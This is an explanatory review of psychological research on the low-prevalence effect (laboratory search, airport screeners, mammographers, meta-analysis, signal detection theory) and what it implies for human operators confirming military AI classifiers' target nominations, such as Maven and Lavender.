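# Low-prevalence effects on operators' detection of rare machine misidentifications

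## What does a confirming operator do, and when are the machine's errors rare?

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists know it mainly from visual search, in which people look for one kind of object among many others. It matters for work such as baggage screening, where real weapons seldom turn up. Checking a machine's identifications, a newer kind of work, may have the same structure. Armed forces now use image classifiers, software that labels objects in pictures and video, to propose military targets, and a person confirms or rejects each proposal. If the classifier is very reliable, nearly every proposal is right, and the person has to find the machine's rare mistakes.

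### The task and its four outcomes

A classifier analyses imagery from a sensor, such as a camera on a drone, and nominates objects as likely targets. The operator looks at each nominated object, and perhaps at other intelligence about the same place, then either rejects the nomination or confirms it, which sends it on towards a decision to strike. The operator does not search the whole scene, so confirmation cannot catch targets that the classifier missed.

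A nomination is correct if the object is a lawful and intended target, and false if it is not. With two possible answers from the operator, this gives four outcomes:

| | Operator confirms | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nomination | Correct confirmation: a real target goes forward | False rejection: a real target drops out |
| False nomination | Missed false nomination: the machine's error goes forward | Caught false nomination: the machine's error stops here |

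Error prevalence is the share of all nominations that are false. The catch rate is the share of false nominations that the operator rejects. The operator's overall accuracy is a different measure and can be misleading. If 1 nomination in 100 is false, an operator who confirmed everything without looking would be right 99% of the time but have a catch rate of zero.

A nomination can be false even when the classifier has classified the object correctly. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a night in 2019 when American software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Both sides agree that the object was a vehicle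 but disagree about who was in it. An operator who checked only whether the label matched the image would have confirmed the nomination whoever was inside.

### Systems in which people confirm nominations

The software in the Barisha case came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to the analysis of drone video. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the steps on screen. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live drone or satellite feeds, and each appears in a yellow box. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the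 strike from the same interface.

Confirmation is one check among several. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists the steps that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised with Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers found potential targets, identified and located them, filtered them down to the lawful and valid ones, ranked them, assigned them to firing units and fired. If an operator misses a false nomination, someone at a later step may still stop it before the wrong object is struck. How much protection the later steps give depends on whether the people there examine the object again or accept the earlier confirmation.

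The human role in this sequence has been shrinking. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the programme, says that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another the human role was becoming supervisory. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson's account is based on reporting from 2023 and 2024. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

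Published error rates for Maven are few and old. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The newsletter Tech Brew reports later results from the US military's own testing. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The Maven figure may include labels on objects that nobody would propose to strike, so it is not quite an error prevalence, but it suggests that an operator would encounter the machine's mistakes throughout the day. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, but gives no newer error rate.

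Figures for how long an operator spends on one Maven nomination are even harder to find. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that ran Maven's imagery analysis, claimed one targeting cell had cut its timeline from hours to minutes in an exercise. But that timeline runs from sensing to engagement, which includes much more than looking at the yellow box. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss what outsiders would need to judge the system. Manson's list includes how short the decisions have become and where an algorithm is or is not reliable.

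Journalists have published both an error rate and a review time for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It is only a partial match for a classifier that marks objects in imagery, and the figures come from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, credits The Guardian and +972 Magazine with reporting a list of 37,000 potential targets and an error rate of 10%. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* relays +972's report that the military considered that rate tolerable. Common Dreams quotes a source, whom +972 calls B., who described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens of targets a day. B. added that the only remaining check was whether the target was a man, which a reviewer could tell from the voice. In a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands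 in Gaza*, the Israeli military answered that analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because B. was describing a practice and the military was stating a rule.

An older air-defence case shows how serious a missed false nomination can be. In the semi-automatic mode of the US Army's Patriot missile system, the machine identifies and ranks threatening radar tracks and a person decides whether to engage. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in Iraq in 2003. In two of them the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track.

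### When false nominations are rare

The number of false nominations a classifier produces depends on both its error rate and how common targets are among the objects it examines.

Suppose that 1 object in 100 is a target, and that the classifier is right about 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets, such as farm vehicles, sheds and parked buses. Out of a million objects, 10,000 are targets, and the classifier nominates 9,900 of them. It also wrongly nominates 9,900 of the 990,000 non-targets. Half of the nominations that reach the operator are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99% of objects, because non-targets outnumber targets 99 to 1.

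If the classifier wrongly flags only 0.01% of non-targets, the number of false nominations falls to 99 and error prevalence falls to about 1%. The table adds two cases. All four cases assume a million objects and a classifier that detects 99% of targets.

| Targets among the objects | Non-targets wrongly flagged | Correct nominations | False nominations | Error prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
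| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 9,900 | 99 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 9,900 | about 10 | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* the share of targets that the classifier detects and *f* the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, then

error prevalence = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

The last row of the table has the same classifier as the second row, but targets are a hundred times scarcer, which raises error prevalence from 1% back to about half. Military planners seem to reason in a similar way. Manson told Bateman that officials argue a rougher algorithm will do in a war at sea once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, because almost anything it detects there belongs to the enemy. The same algorithm over a city would pass its operators a very different mix of targets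 and errors.

The detection rate, the figure people often quote for a classifier, has much less effect on error prevalence. If the classifier in the second row found only half of the targets, error prevalence would rise from 1% to just under 2%. Developers can use this by raising the score an object must reach before the classifier nominates it, which usually reduces false nominations but makes the classifier miss more targets.

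When half of the machine's nominations are wrong, the operator sees it fail constantly and has good reason to check carefully or to stop using it. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's first users in Somalia quickly stopped using the algorithms, which were picking up everything. When only 1% or 0.1% of nominations are wrong, the operator confirms one correct nomination after another and may go a long time without seeing a false one. This is the situation in which the low-prevalence effect is a concern. No published figure for Maven or Lavender shows an error rate this low, and even Lavender's reported rate is 10%. But error rates should move toward this level as classifiers improve, at least where targets are reasonably common.

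### Sensitivity and criterion

An operator may let a false nomination through because it looks just like a correct one, or because it looks slightly odd but the operator wants more evidence before overruling the machine. Signal detection theory, psychology's standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, provides separate measures of these two causes.

Suppose that every nomination leaves the operator with some impression that something is wrong, for instance because the outline does not fit or the vehicle is parked outside a school. False nominations leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread (the standard deviation) around each. It expresses how well the operator can tell false nominations from correct ones, whatever the operator's bias. The criterion, written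 *c*, is how strong the impression must be before the operator rejects. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two averages, and a higher one means that the operator demands more evidence before calling a nomination false. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve,

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)]

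where the false rejection rate is the share of correct nominations that the operator rejects.

An operator with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 catches 84% of false nominations and wrongly rejects 16% of correct ones. If the criterion moves to 1 and sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate drops to 50% and the false rejection rate to about 2%. The operator can still tell false nominations from correct ones as well as before, but now lets through half of the machine's errors instead of 16%.

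The criterion might move in that direction because an operator at the first setting rejects many real targets. Out of 10,000 nominations, 1% of them false, that operator catches 84 of the 100 false nominations but rejects about 1,570 real targets. At the second setting, the operator catches 50 and rejects about 225 real targets. A commander who saw the first figures might well ask the operator to reject fewer nominations.

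Low sensitivity is a separate problem that changing the criterion cannot fix. The voice check that B. described could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from any other man, however cautious the listener, because both were equally likely to pass.

### How often the operator would meet an error

On some days after Russia's 2022 invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps passed as many as 70 targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, according to Kraus. If a targeting cell checked 70 nominations a day and 1 in 100 were false, it would see a false one every day or two. At 1 in 1,000, it would see one about every two weeks, and any single operator in the cell would see one less often. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, by CSIS's account. At 1,000 nominations a day, even an error prevalence of 1 in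 100 would leave ten false ones to catch. If operators caught 90% of them, one would go forward each day, compared with five if they caught 50%.

The classifier's test scores don't measure whether an operator will still catch a false nomination when only one nomination in a hundred, or one in a thousand, is false. The catch rate also depends on the person, the display and the time allowed for each decision. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue on similar grounds that evaluators of military AI should examine the model together with its interfaces, its operators, the command structure and the operational tempo.

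## How often are rare targets missed in laboratories and at airport checkpoints?

Most measurements of how well people detect things that appear once in a hundred times or less come from studies of visual search. In these studies, a target is whatever the searcher is looking for, such as a knife in a bag or a tumour in a breast X-ray. Target prevalence is the share of bags or images that contain a target, and a false alarm is a report of a target where there is none. For an operator checking a classifier, a false nomination corresponds to a bag with a knife in it, a correct nomination to a harmless bag, and a false rejection to a false alarm.

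### Volunteers in the laboratory

Radiologists were the first to ask whether rarity affects detection. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, drew psychologists to the question. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered displays that imitated X-rayed baggage, with no time limit. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They made very few false alarms.

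Overall accuracy is misleading here too, because it rose as tools became rarer, even though the volunteers got worse at detecting them. Missed tools made up 3.5% of all answers at 50% prevalence but only 0.3% at 1% prevalence.

Searches of luggage X-rays gave a similar result. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes an experiment in which members of the public searched these images for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats at 50% prevalence (for example, 20 threats in 40 bags) and about 40% at 2% prevalence (20 threats in 1,000 bags). The threat objects were the same in both conditions, so they were no harder to see at 2%.

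Baggage images stay still while searchers look at them, so Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether the low-prevalence effect also appears when people only glimpse a moving scene. Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and reported whether each clip showed a hazard that would require the driver to respond, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. After each clip, they learned whether they had answered correctly. One group saw hazards in 50% of the clips in one session and in 4% in a session on another day. A second group did the same at 10% and 1%.

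| Clips with a hazard | Hazards shown to each driver | Drivers | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 220 in 440 clips | 16 | 18.2% |
| 10% | 40 in 400 clips | 32 | 36.6% |
| 4% | 20 in 500 clips | 16 | 39.7% |
| 1% | 5 in 500 clips | 32 | 56.9% |

The figure for 1% is the least certain because each driver saw only five hazards in that session, so one missed hazard changed that driver's miss rate by 20 percentage points. Kosovicheva and colleagues checked whether the small number of hazards had produced the result by cutting the 10% session down to its first 50 clips, which contained five hazards on average. Drivers missed 30.2% of the hazards in those clips, still far below 56.9%.

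False alarms fell from 8.6% of the hazard-free clips at 50% prevalence to 1.4% at 4%. The drivers' criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, but their sensitivity did not change significantly (2.31 at 50%, 2.53 at 4%). By these measures, they could still tell a hazard from ordinary traffic but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

The same team also let drivers correct answers they had given by mistake, but the drivers still missed 34.1% of hazards at 4% prevalence, compared with 18.0% at 50%. In the sessions at 10% and 1% prevalence, half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events and should look out for them. The warning made no significant difference, but removing feedback did. Drivers who weren't told whether each answer was right missed 26.6% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures in the table therefore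 describe drivers who received feedback after every clip, not a fixed limit on human performance.

### Below one in a thousand

Laboratories seldom test prevalences far below 1%, because the sessions become too long. At 0.1%, a volunteer would have to search 20,000 displays to encounter 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items, some of which appeared far more often than others.

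The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty kinds appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these items only 27% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs fitted a logarithmic curve relating how often an item appeared to how often players found it. On such a curve, detection drops by about the same number of percentage points each time an item becomes ten times rarer. The curve accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items (adjusted *R*² = 0.92).

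Unlike the laboratory experiments, the game used different objects as its rare and common items, and some of the rare ones may have been harder to recognise. Players also had less practice with them. Frequency predicts detection closely in these data, but the 65-point gap between 92% and 27% may be partly due to the items themselves.

The game's frequencies are also for single kinds of item, whereas the laboratory studies varied how often any target appeared. Stephen Mitroff told the Association for Psychological Science that in real searches, too, each kind of target is rarer than targets overall. About 1 mammogram in 100 or 200 shows a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. A classifier's mistakes also come in different kinds. If 1 nomination in 100 is false and the errors fall into ten equally common types, such as a crane mistaken for a launcher or a school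 bus mistaken for a troop carrier, an operator will see each type only once in a thousand nominations. If operators respond to the frequency of each type, as the players seem to have done, they could catch a smaller share of errors than the overall error prevalence would suggest.

### Does training protect?

Volunteers and game players know that nobody will die if they miss a knife. Professional searchers have training, experience and a reason to care, so they might be less susceptible to the low-prevalence effect.

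In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and three colleagues report that 125 newly trained American screeners searched five sets of simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. At most 5% of the bags in the first three sets and the last contained a threat, compared with half in the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, so recent training had not removed the prevalence effect. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that some of this improvement carried over to the last set. But practice and feedback may also have contributed to the improvement, because the fourth set came after the first three and, unlike them, gave screeners feedback after each bag. The design cannot separate these influences from prevalence.

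Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, made a cleaner comparison with 71 working screeners, who averaged two years in the job. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, gives the details. Each screener took an hour-long test twice, three to five weeks apart. A gun, knife or explosive device was in 50% of the bags in one test and 12.5% in the other, and the order of the tests varied between screeners. At the lower prevalence, screeners detected a smaller share of the threats and made fewer false alarms, and both differences were far too large to be chance. After allowance for the other factors in the design, prevalence accounted for 36% of the remaining variation in detection and 63% of the remaining variation in false alarms.

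One threat in eight bags is well above the 1–4% of bags to which airports add images of fictional threats. If professionals change their behaviour between one in two and one in eight, they could change it further at realistic frequencies, which this experiment did not test. Although the screeners knew the prevalence before each test began, their criterion kept moving for the first 20 minutes before settling, which suggests that they had to experience the frequency of threats to adjust to it fully. A test of a few minutes might have found a smaller effect.

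*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites a much higher figure, from a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of their targets. The figure has no high-prevalence comparison, so it does not show how many targets the screeners missed because the targets were rare. They may have missed some because of good concealment, poor equipment or haste.

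### A problem with measuring sensitivity

The screeners' sensitivity, calculated in the usual way as *d′*, was higher when threats were rare, which raises a technical question about the claim that rarity does not affect sensitivity. The screeners also worked faster when threats were rare. Buser finds it implausible that people become both better and faster at finding threats when there are fewer of them, and suspects a problem with the measure.

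The formula for *d′* assumes that the observer's impressions vary equally from case to case whether or not a target is present. In baggage images they probably don't. Threats differ a great deal in how visible they are, so the impressions from bags with a threat spread more widely than those from harmless bags. When the spreads are unequal, a change in the criterion alone can look like a change in *d′*. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, examined an alternative measure that allows for this:

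*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(share of targets detected) − *s* × *z*(false alarm rate)]

Here *s* is the spread of impressions when no target is present, divided by the spread when one is present. If the two spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and *d*ₐ equals *d′*. For baggage images, several studies have put *s* at about 0.6, and the estimate for Buser's screeners was 0.65.

In the road-hazard results, this choice determines whether sensitivity appears to rise or fall. When hazards drop from 50% of clips to 4%, the *d′* calculated from the drivers' average rates rises from 2.27 to 2.46, but the *d*ₐ calculated from the same rates with *s* set to 0.6 falls from 2.09 to 1.92. Nobody has shown that 0.6 is the right value for road scenes, and both changes are small compared with the change in criterion. Still, sensitivity could have fallen modestly in a trial that found *d′* unchanged.

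### Mammographers at work

All of these experiments took place outside normal working conditions. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured detection during real work in the breast-screening service of a Boston hospital. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with a confirmed cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious patient details and inserted them into the normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted case went to one of the fourteen specialist radiologists on the rota, none of whom reported noticing that a case was not a real patient's. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, this time knowing they were in a study.

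The table sets out the results. The last two rows apply the formulas for *d′* and *c* to the published percentages.

| | Normal clinical work | Study session |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The images therefore contained enough information for a specialist to detect each missed cancer. Evans and colleagues excluded from the later session any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, so the readers are unlikely to have found these cancers by remembering the images.

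The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation should have had the opposite effect, since the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them in the clinic. But a false alarm in the study session would not bring a woman back for further tests, so a radiologist could call a doubtful case abnormal without harming anyone. That alone might have lowered the criterion.

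The calculated criterion was higher in the clinic, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but sensitivity was also lower. The clinical part had only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, so chance could easily produce a difference in sensitivity of that size, and the drop in false alarms was not statistically significant either. The study is good evidence that specialists miss more cancers in routine work than in an enriched test with the same images. It is weaker evidence that a change of criterion explains the whole gap, because routine work may also make it harder to tell cancers from normal tissue.

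Not every medical study has found the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima et al., 2013) compared searches for different kinds of lesion and found no increase in misses for the rare ones, even among novices. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind. That fits the signal-detection account, in which a higher criterion adds few misses if almost every target leaves an impression well above it. A classifier's errors could also vary in how easy they are to detect. An operator who demanded more evidence might still catch every tractor that the machine had called a tank, but miss civilian lorries that it had mistaken for similar-looking military ones.

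### The pooled evidence

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) reports the largest meta-analysis of the subject so far. It statistically combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each study had to include one condition with targets in 1–30% of trials and another with targets in 40–60%. The meta-analysis includes the screener experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger but not the road-hazard study, the test of new American screeners or the Boston mammography study, so those three studies are additional evidence.

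Caruso and colleagues put the experiments on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative *g* means the value was higher when targets were rare. For the criterion, *g* was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. If people's criteria are normally distributed, the average searcher at low prevalence was more reluctant to report a target than about 96% of searchers at medium prevalence.

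For sensitivity, *g* was 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37. This range includes zero, so there was no reliable change in either direction. However, the analysis used *d′*, so the doubts about unequal spreads apply here too. If true sensitivity had stayed the same in tasks like baggage search, *d′* should have risen slightly as targets became rare. An unchanged *d′* may therefore mean that true sensitivity fell slightly.

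A *g* of −1.80 measures the change in criterion relative to the variation in the scores. It can't be converted directly into a number of extra misses, because that also depends on how hard the targets are to see. Caruso and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which the result of a future study should fall. For the criterion, the interval runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so a new study of visual search would very probably find a shift towards reluctance, but the shift could be very large or barely noticeable. For sensitivity, it runs from −0.66 to 0.92, so a single study may well find either an increase or a decrease.

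The criterion moved further in experiments that gave searchers feedback after each trial, and in those with a wider gap between the two prevalences. Each extra 10 percentage points of gap was associated with an additional shift of about half a standard deviation. People seem to adjust gradually as targets become scarcer, rather than only once targets fall below a particular frequency.

Expertise made no detectable difference. Radiologists and security officers shifted their criterion about as much as novices did, which agrees with the separate studies of professionals. A modest advantage for experts could still exist, because it would be hard to detect across such varied experiments. The kind of image did not reliably matter either. Horowitz's 2017 meta-analysis of 37 comparisons from 13 publications had found smaller shifts for simulated baggage and larger ones for simple shapes. Caruso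 and colleagues, who had more data and a better method for handling several results from one publication, did not reproduce the difference for baggage and had too few studies of shapes for a reliable test.

The average shift of −1.80 may be too large. Smaller and less precise studies tended to report bigger shifts, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a likelier cause, and add that even a good number of unpublished null results would not reverse so strong an effect. Both points are reasonable, but they support the direction of the effect more than its size. The team also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria, because the publications did not report enough data, and those comparisons might have given a different average.

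The evidence is thinnest at the frequencies that matter most for a very reliable classifier. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of trials, and few studies went below 1%. If extended downwards, its straight-line relation predicts almost no further change between 1% and 0.1%, because the distance from 50% prevalence grows by less than one percentage point. The logarithmic curve from Airport Scanner predicts that detection would fall as much over that range as it does between 10% and 1%. Both relations predict more misses at 1% than at 10%, but their predictions differ greatly for an operator who sees one false nomination in a thousand.

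## Why do people miss what is rare?

A person who misses a knife in an X-rayed bag may have stopped searching before reaching it, looked at it without recognising it, or recognised it and pressed the wrong key. Psychologists have proposed that rarity makes all three mistakes more likely. When an operator confirms a classifier's nominations, the classifier has already drawn a box around the object. The box should protect the operator from much of the effect if people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching too soon, but it would not protect against a growing reluctance to report them.

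### Two thresholds

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposes a model in which rarity alters two separate decisions. A searcher judges one item in the image at a time and moves on if it does not look like a target. The criterion is how much evidence the searcher needs to call an item a target, and the quitting threshold is how long the searcher continues before answering that there is no target. When targets become rare, the criterion rises and the quitting threshold falls, so searchers need more evidence about each item and examine fewer items.

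Wolfe and Van Wert tested a simpler explanation, that people make errors because they speed up whichever answer they give most often. According to Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 98% of the simulated bags in their experiment contained a target. Searchers made more false alarms, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, but they did not speed up their very frequent "yes" answers.

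In another experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert gradually lowered prevalence from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it again over the next 500. The criterion and the time people took to answer "no" both fell and rose with prevalence. Sensitivity and the time people took to report a target did not change. They concluded that a change in one overall criterion could not explain the results.

Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) measured how much sooner people give up searching when targets are rare, in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*. Fifteen volunteers searched simulated bags for guns and knives. When 94% of bags held a weapon, they took an average of 2.7 seconds to decide that a bag held none. This fell to 1.5 seconds at 50% prevalence and 1.2 seconds at 6%. Over the same range, the share of weapons they missed rose from 2% to 6% and then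 15%.

An operator judging one boxed object has less to search but can still stop looking too soon. Recognising a lorry's outline takes a moment, while noticing the school next to it or opening a second image takes longer. A lower quitting threshold could therefore make an operator miss false nominations that are apparent only from the surroundings.

### The criterion that minimises cost

A stricter criterion may be reasonable when machine errors are rare. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes the expected harm from an operator's mistakes. If the harm from each miss and each false alarm stays the same, that criterion becomes stricter as machine errors become rarer.

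Suppose that a nomination leaves the operator with an impression of a certain strength, and that *p* is the error prevalence. Rejecting is the cheaper choice if

*p* × (probability of this impression if the nomination is false) × (cost of a missed false nomination)

is greater than

(1 − *p*) × (probability of this impression if the nomination is correct) × (cost of a false rejection).

The operator should therefore reject when the first probability is more than β times the second, where

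ln β = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] + ln(cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed false nomination).

If impressions of false and correct nominations follow two normal curves with the same spread, this translates into a criterion of

*c* = ln β / *d′*.

The table applies the formula to an operator with a sensitivity of 2.5.

| Error prevalence | Cost of a missed false nomination, in false rejections | Best criterion (*c*) | False nominations missed | Correct nominations rejected |
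|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.76 | 93% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct nomination, the best policy at 1% error prevalence is to let 72% of the machine's errors through. Out of 10,000 nominations, 100 of them false, an operator following this policy would miss 72 false nominations and reject about 10 correct ones, making about 82 mistakes. An operator who kept the neutral criterion of zero would miss only 11 false nominations but reject about 1,050 correct ones. An operator who confirmed everything without checking would make 100 mistakes, only about 18 more than under the best policy.

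The two errors are unlikely to be equally bad when the false nomination is a school bus. If missing a false nomination is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the two logarithms cancel at 1% prevalence and the best criterion returns to zero. The operator then catches 89% of the false nominations but still rejects 11% of the real targets. At 0.1% prevalence, the ratio would have to be 999 to 1 for the same result. To catch most very rare errors, a command therefore has to accept many false rejections or raise sensitivity.

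People move their criterion in the direction the formula gives, but not far enough. In a study by Ishibashi and colleagues, volunteers had a sensitivity of 3.6 at both 6% and 94% prevalence. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, their criterion should have been 0.76 at 6% and −0.76 at 94%, but it was 0.6 and −0.3. Treating one error as worse than the other can't easily explain the difference. The criterion at 6% would suit someone who thought a missed weapon was nearly twice as bad as a false alarm. The criterion at 94% would suit someone who thought a false alarm was about five times as bad as a missed weapon. These were the same people doing the same task, so they more likely adjusted too little in both directions.

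The drivers in the road-hazard study also adjusted too little. Their criterion rose by 0.75 between 50% and 4% prevalence, but the optimal rise under the formula, with both kinds of error weighted equally, was about 1.26. In both studies people moved about 60% as far as the formula's optimum. An operator with a sensitivity of 2.5 who did the same at 1% prevalence would miss about 44% of false nominations. That figure is only illustrative, because people in both studies learned after every answer whether they were right, which few operators do.

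### Hasty key presses

Someone who has answered "no" a hundred times in a row may press "no" again just as the target comes into view. Fleck and Mitroff tested how often this happens in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They had twenty young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let ten of them reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next trial. None of the participants received feedback.

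| Displays with a tool | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed by the correction group before correcting | Missed by the correction group after correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections changed a "no" to a "yes" after a missed tool. Even people without the correction key slowed down just after missing a rare tool, as if they had noticed the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the rare tools but answered too quickly, and that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers.

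The figures support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. After corrections, the miss rate was still more than twice as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten participants and 20 rare tools each, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. When they used realistic baggage images, the low-prevalence effect persisted even though people could correct their answers, as it did for the drivers watching road hazards. Wolfe and his colleagues had also tried penalising volunteers for very fast answers, which slowed them down but left miss rates fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that these volunteers might have waited before starting to search, in which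 case the extra time would not have helped.

Haste is unlikely to cause misses when the work is slow. Fleck and Mitroff say radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they did not expect hasty answers to explain radiologists' errors. An operator who confirms nominations in quick succession is more like the volunteers looking for tools, and may realise a second too late that a nomination looked wrong, which helps only if the operator can still withdraw the confirmation.

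### Failing to recognise what is in view

The causes most relevant to a confirming operator are those that persist when the object is already in front of the person. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) investigated these in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, using eye tracking and rapid serial presentation across four experiments. In rapid serial presentation, pictures appear one after another for a fixed time, so the viewer cannot end a trial early by answering "no". People still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Viewing pictures this way resembles the operator's task more closely than searching a crowded image does, although the operator usually has longer to look.

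Eye tracking can show whether a searcher looked at a target before missing it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 10% of displays held a target. In 76% of the misses, the searcher had never looked at the target. In the other 24%, the searcher had looked at it and still answered "no". When targets were rare, searchers also spent less time on each distractor (a non-target item) and more time on each target, as though they expected every item to be a distractor and took longer to accept that one was a target.

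A box around the object should prevent many of the misses in which the searcher never looked at it. It wouldn't necessarily cut the low-prevalence effect to a quarter for an operator, because the 76% covers all misses in a crowded display at one prevalence, not just the extra misses caused by rarity. An operator can also look at the boxed vehicle without looking at the detail that shows it was misidentified.

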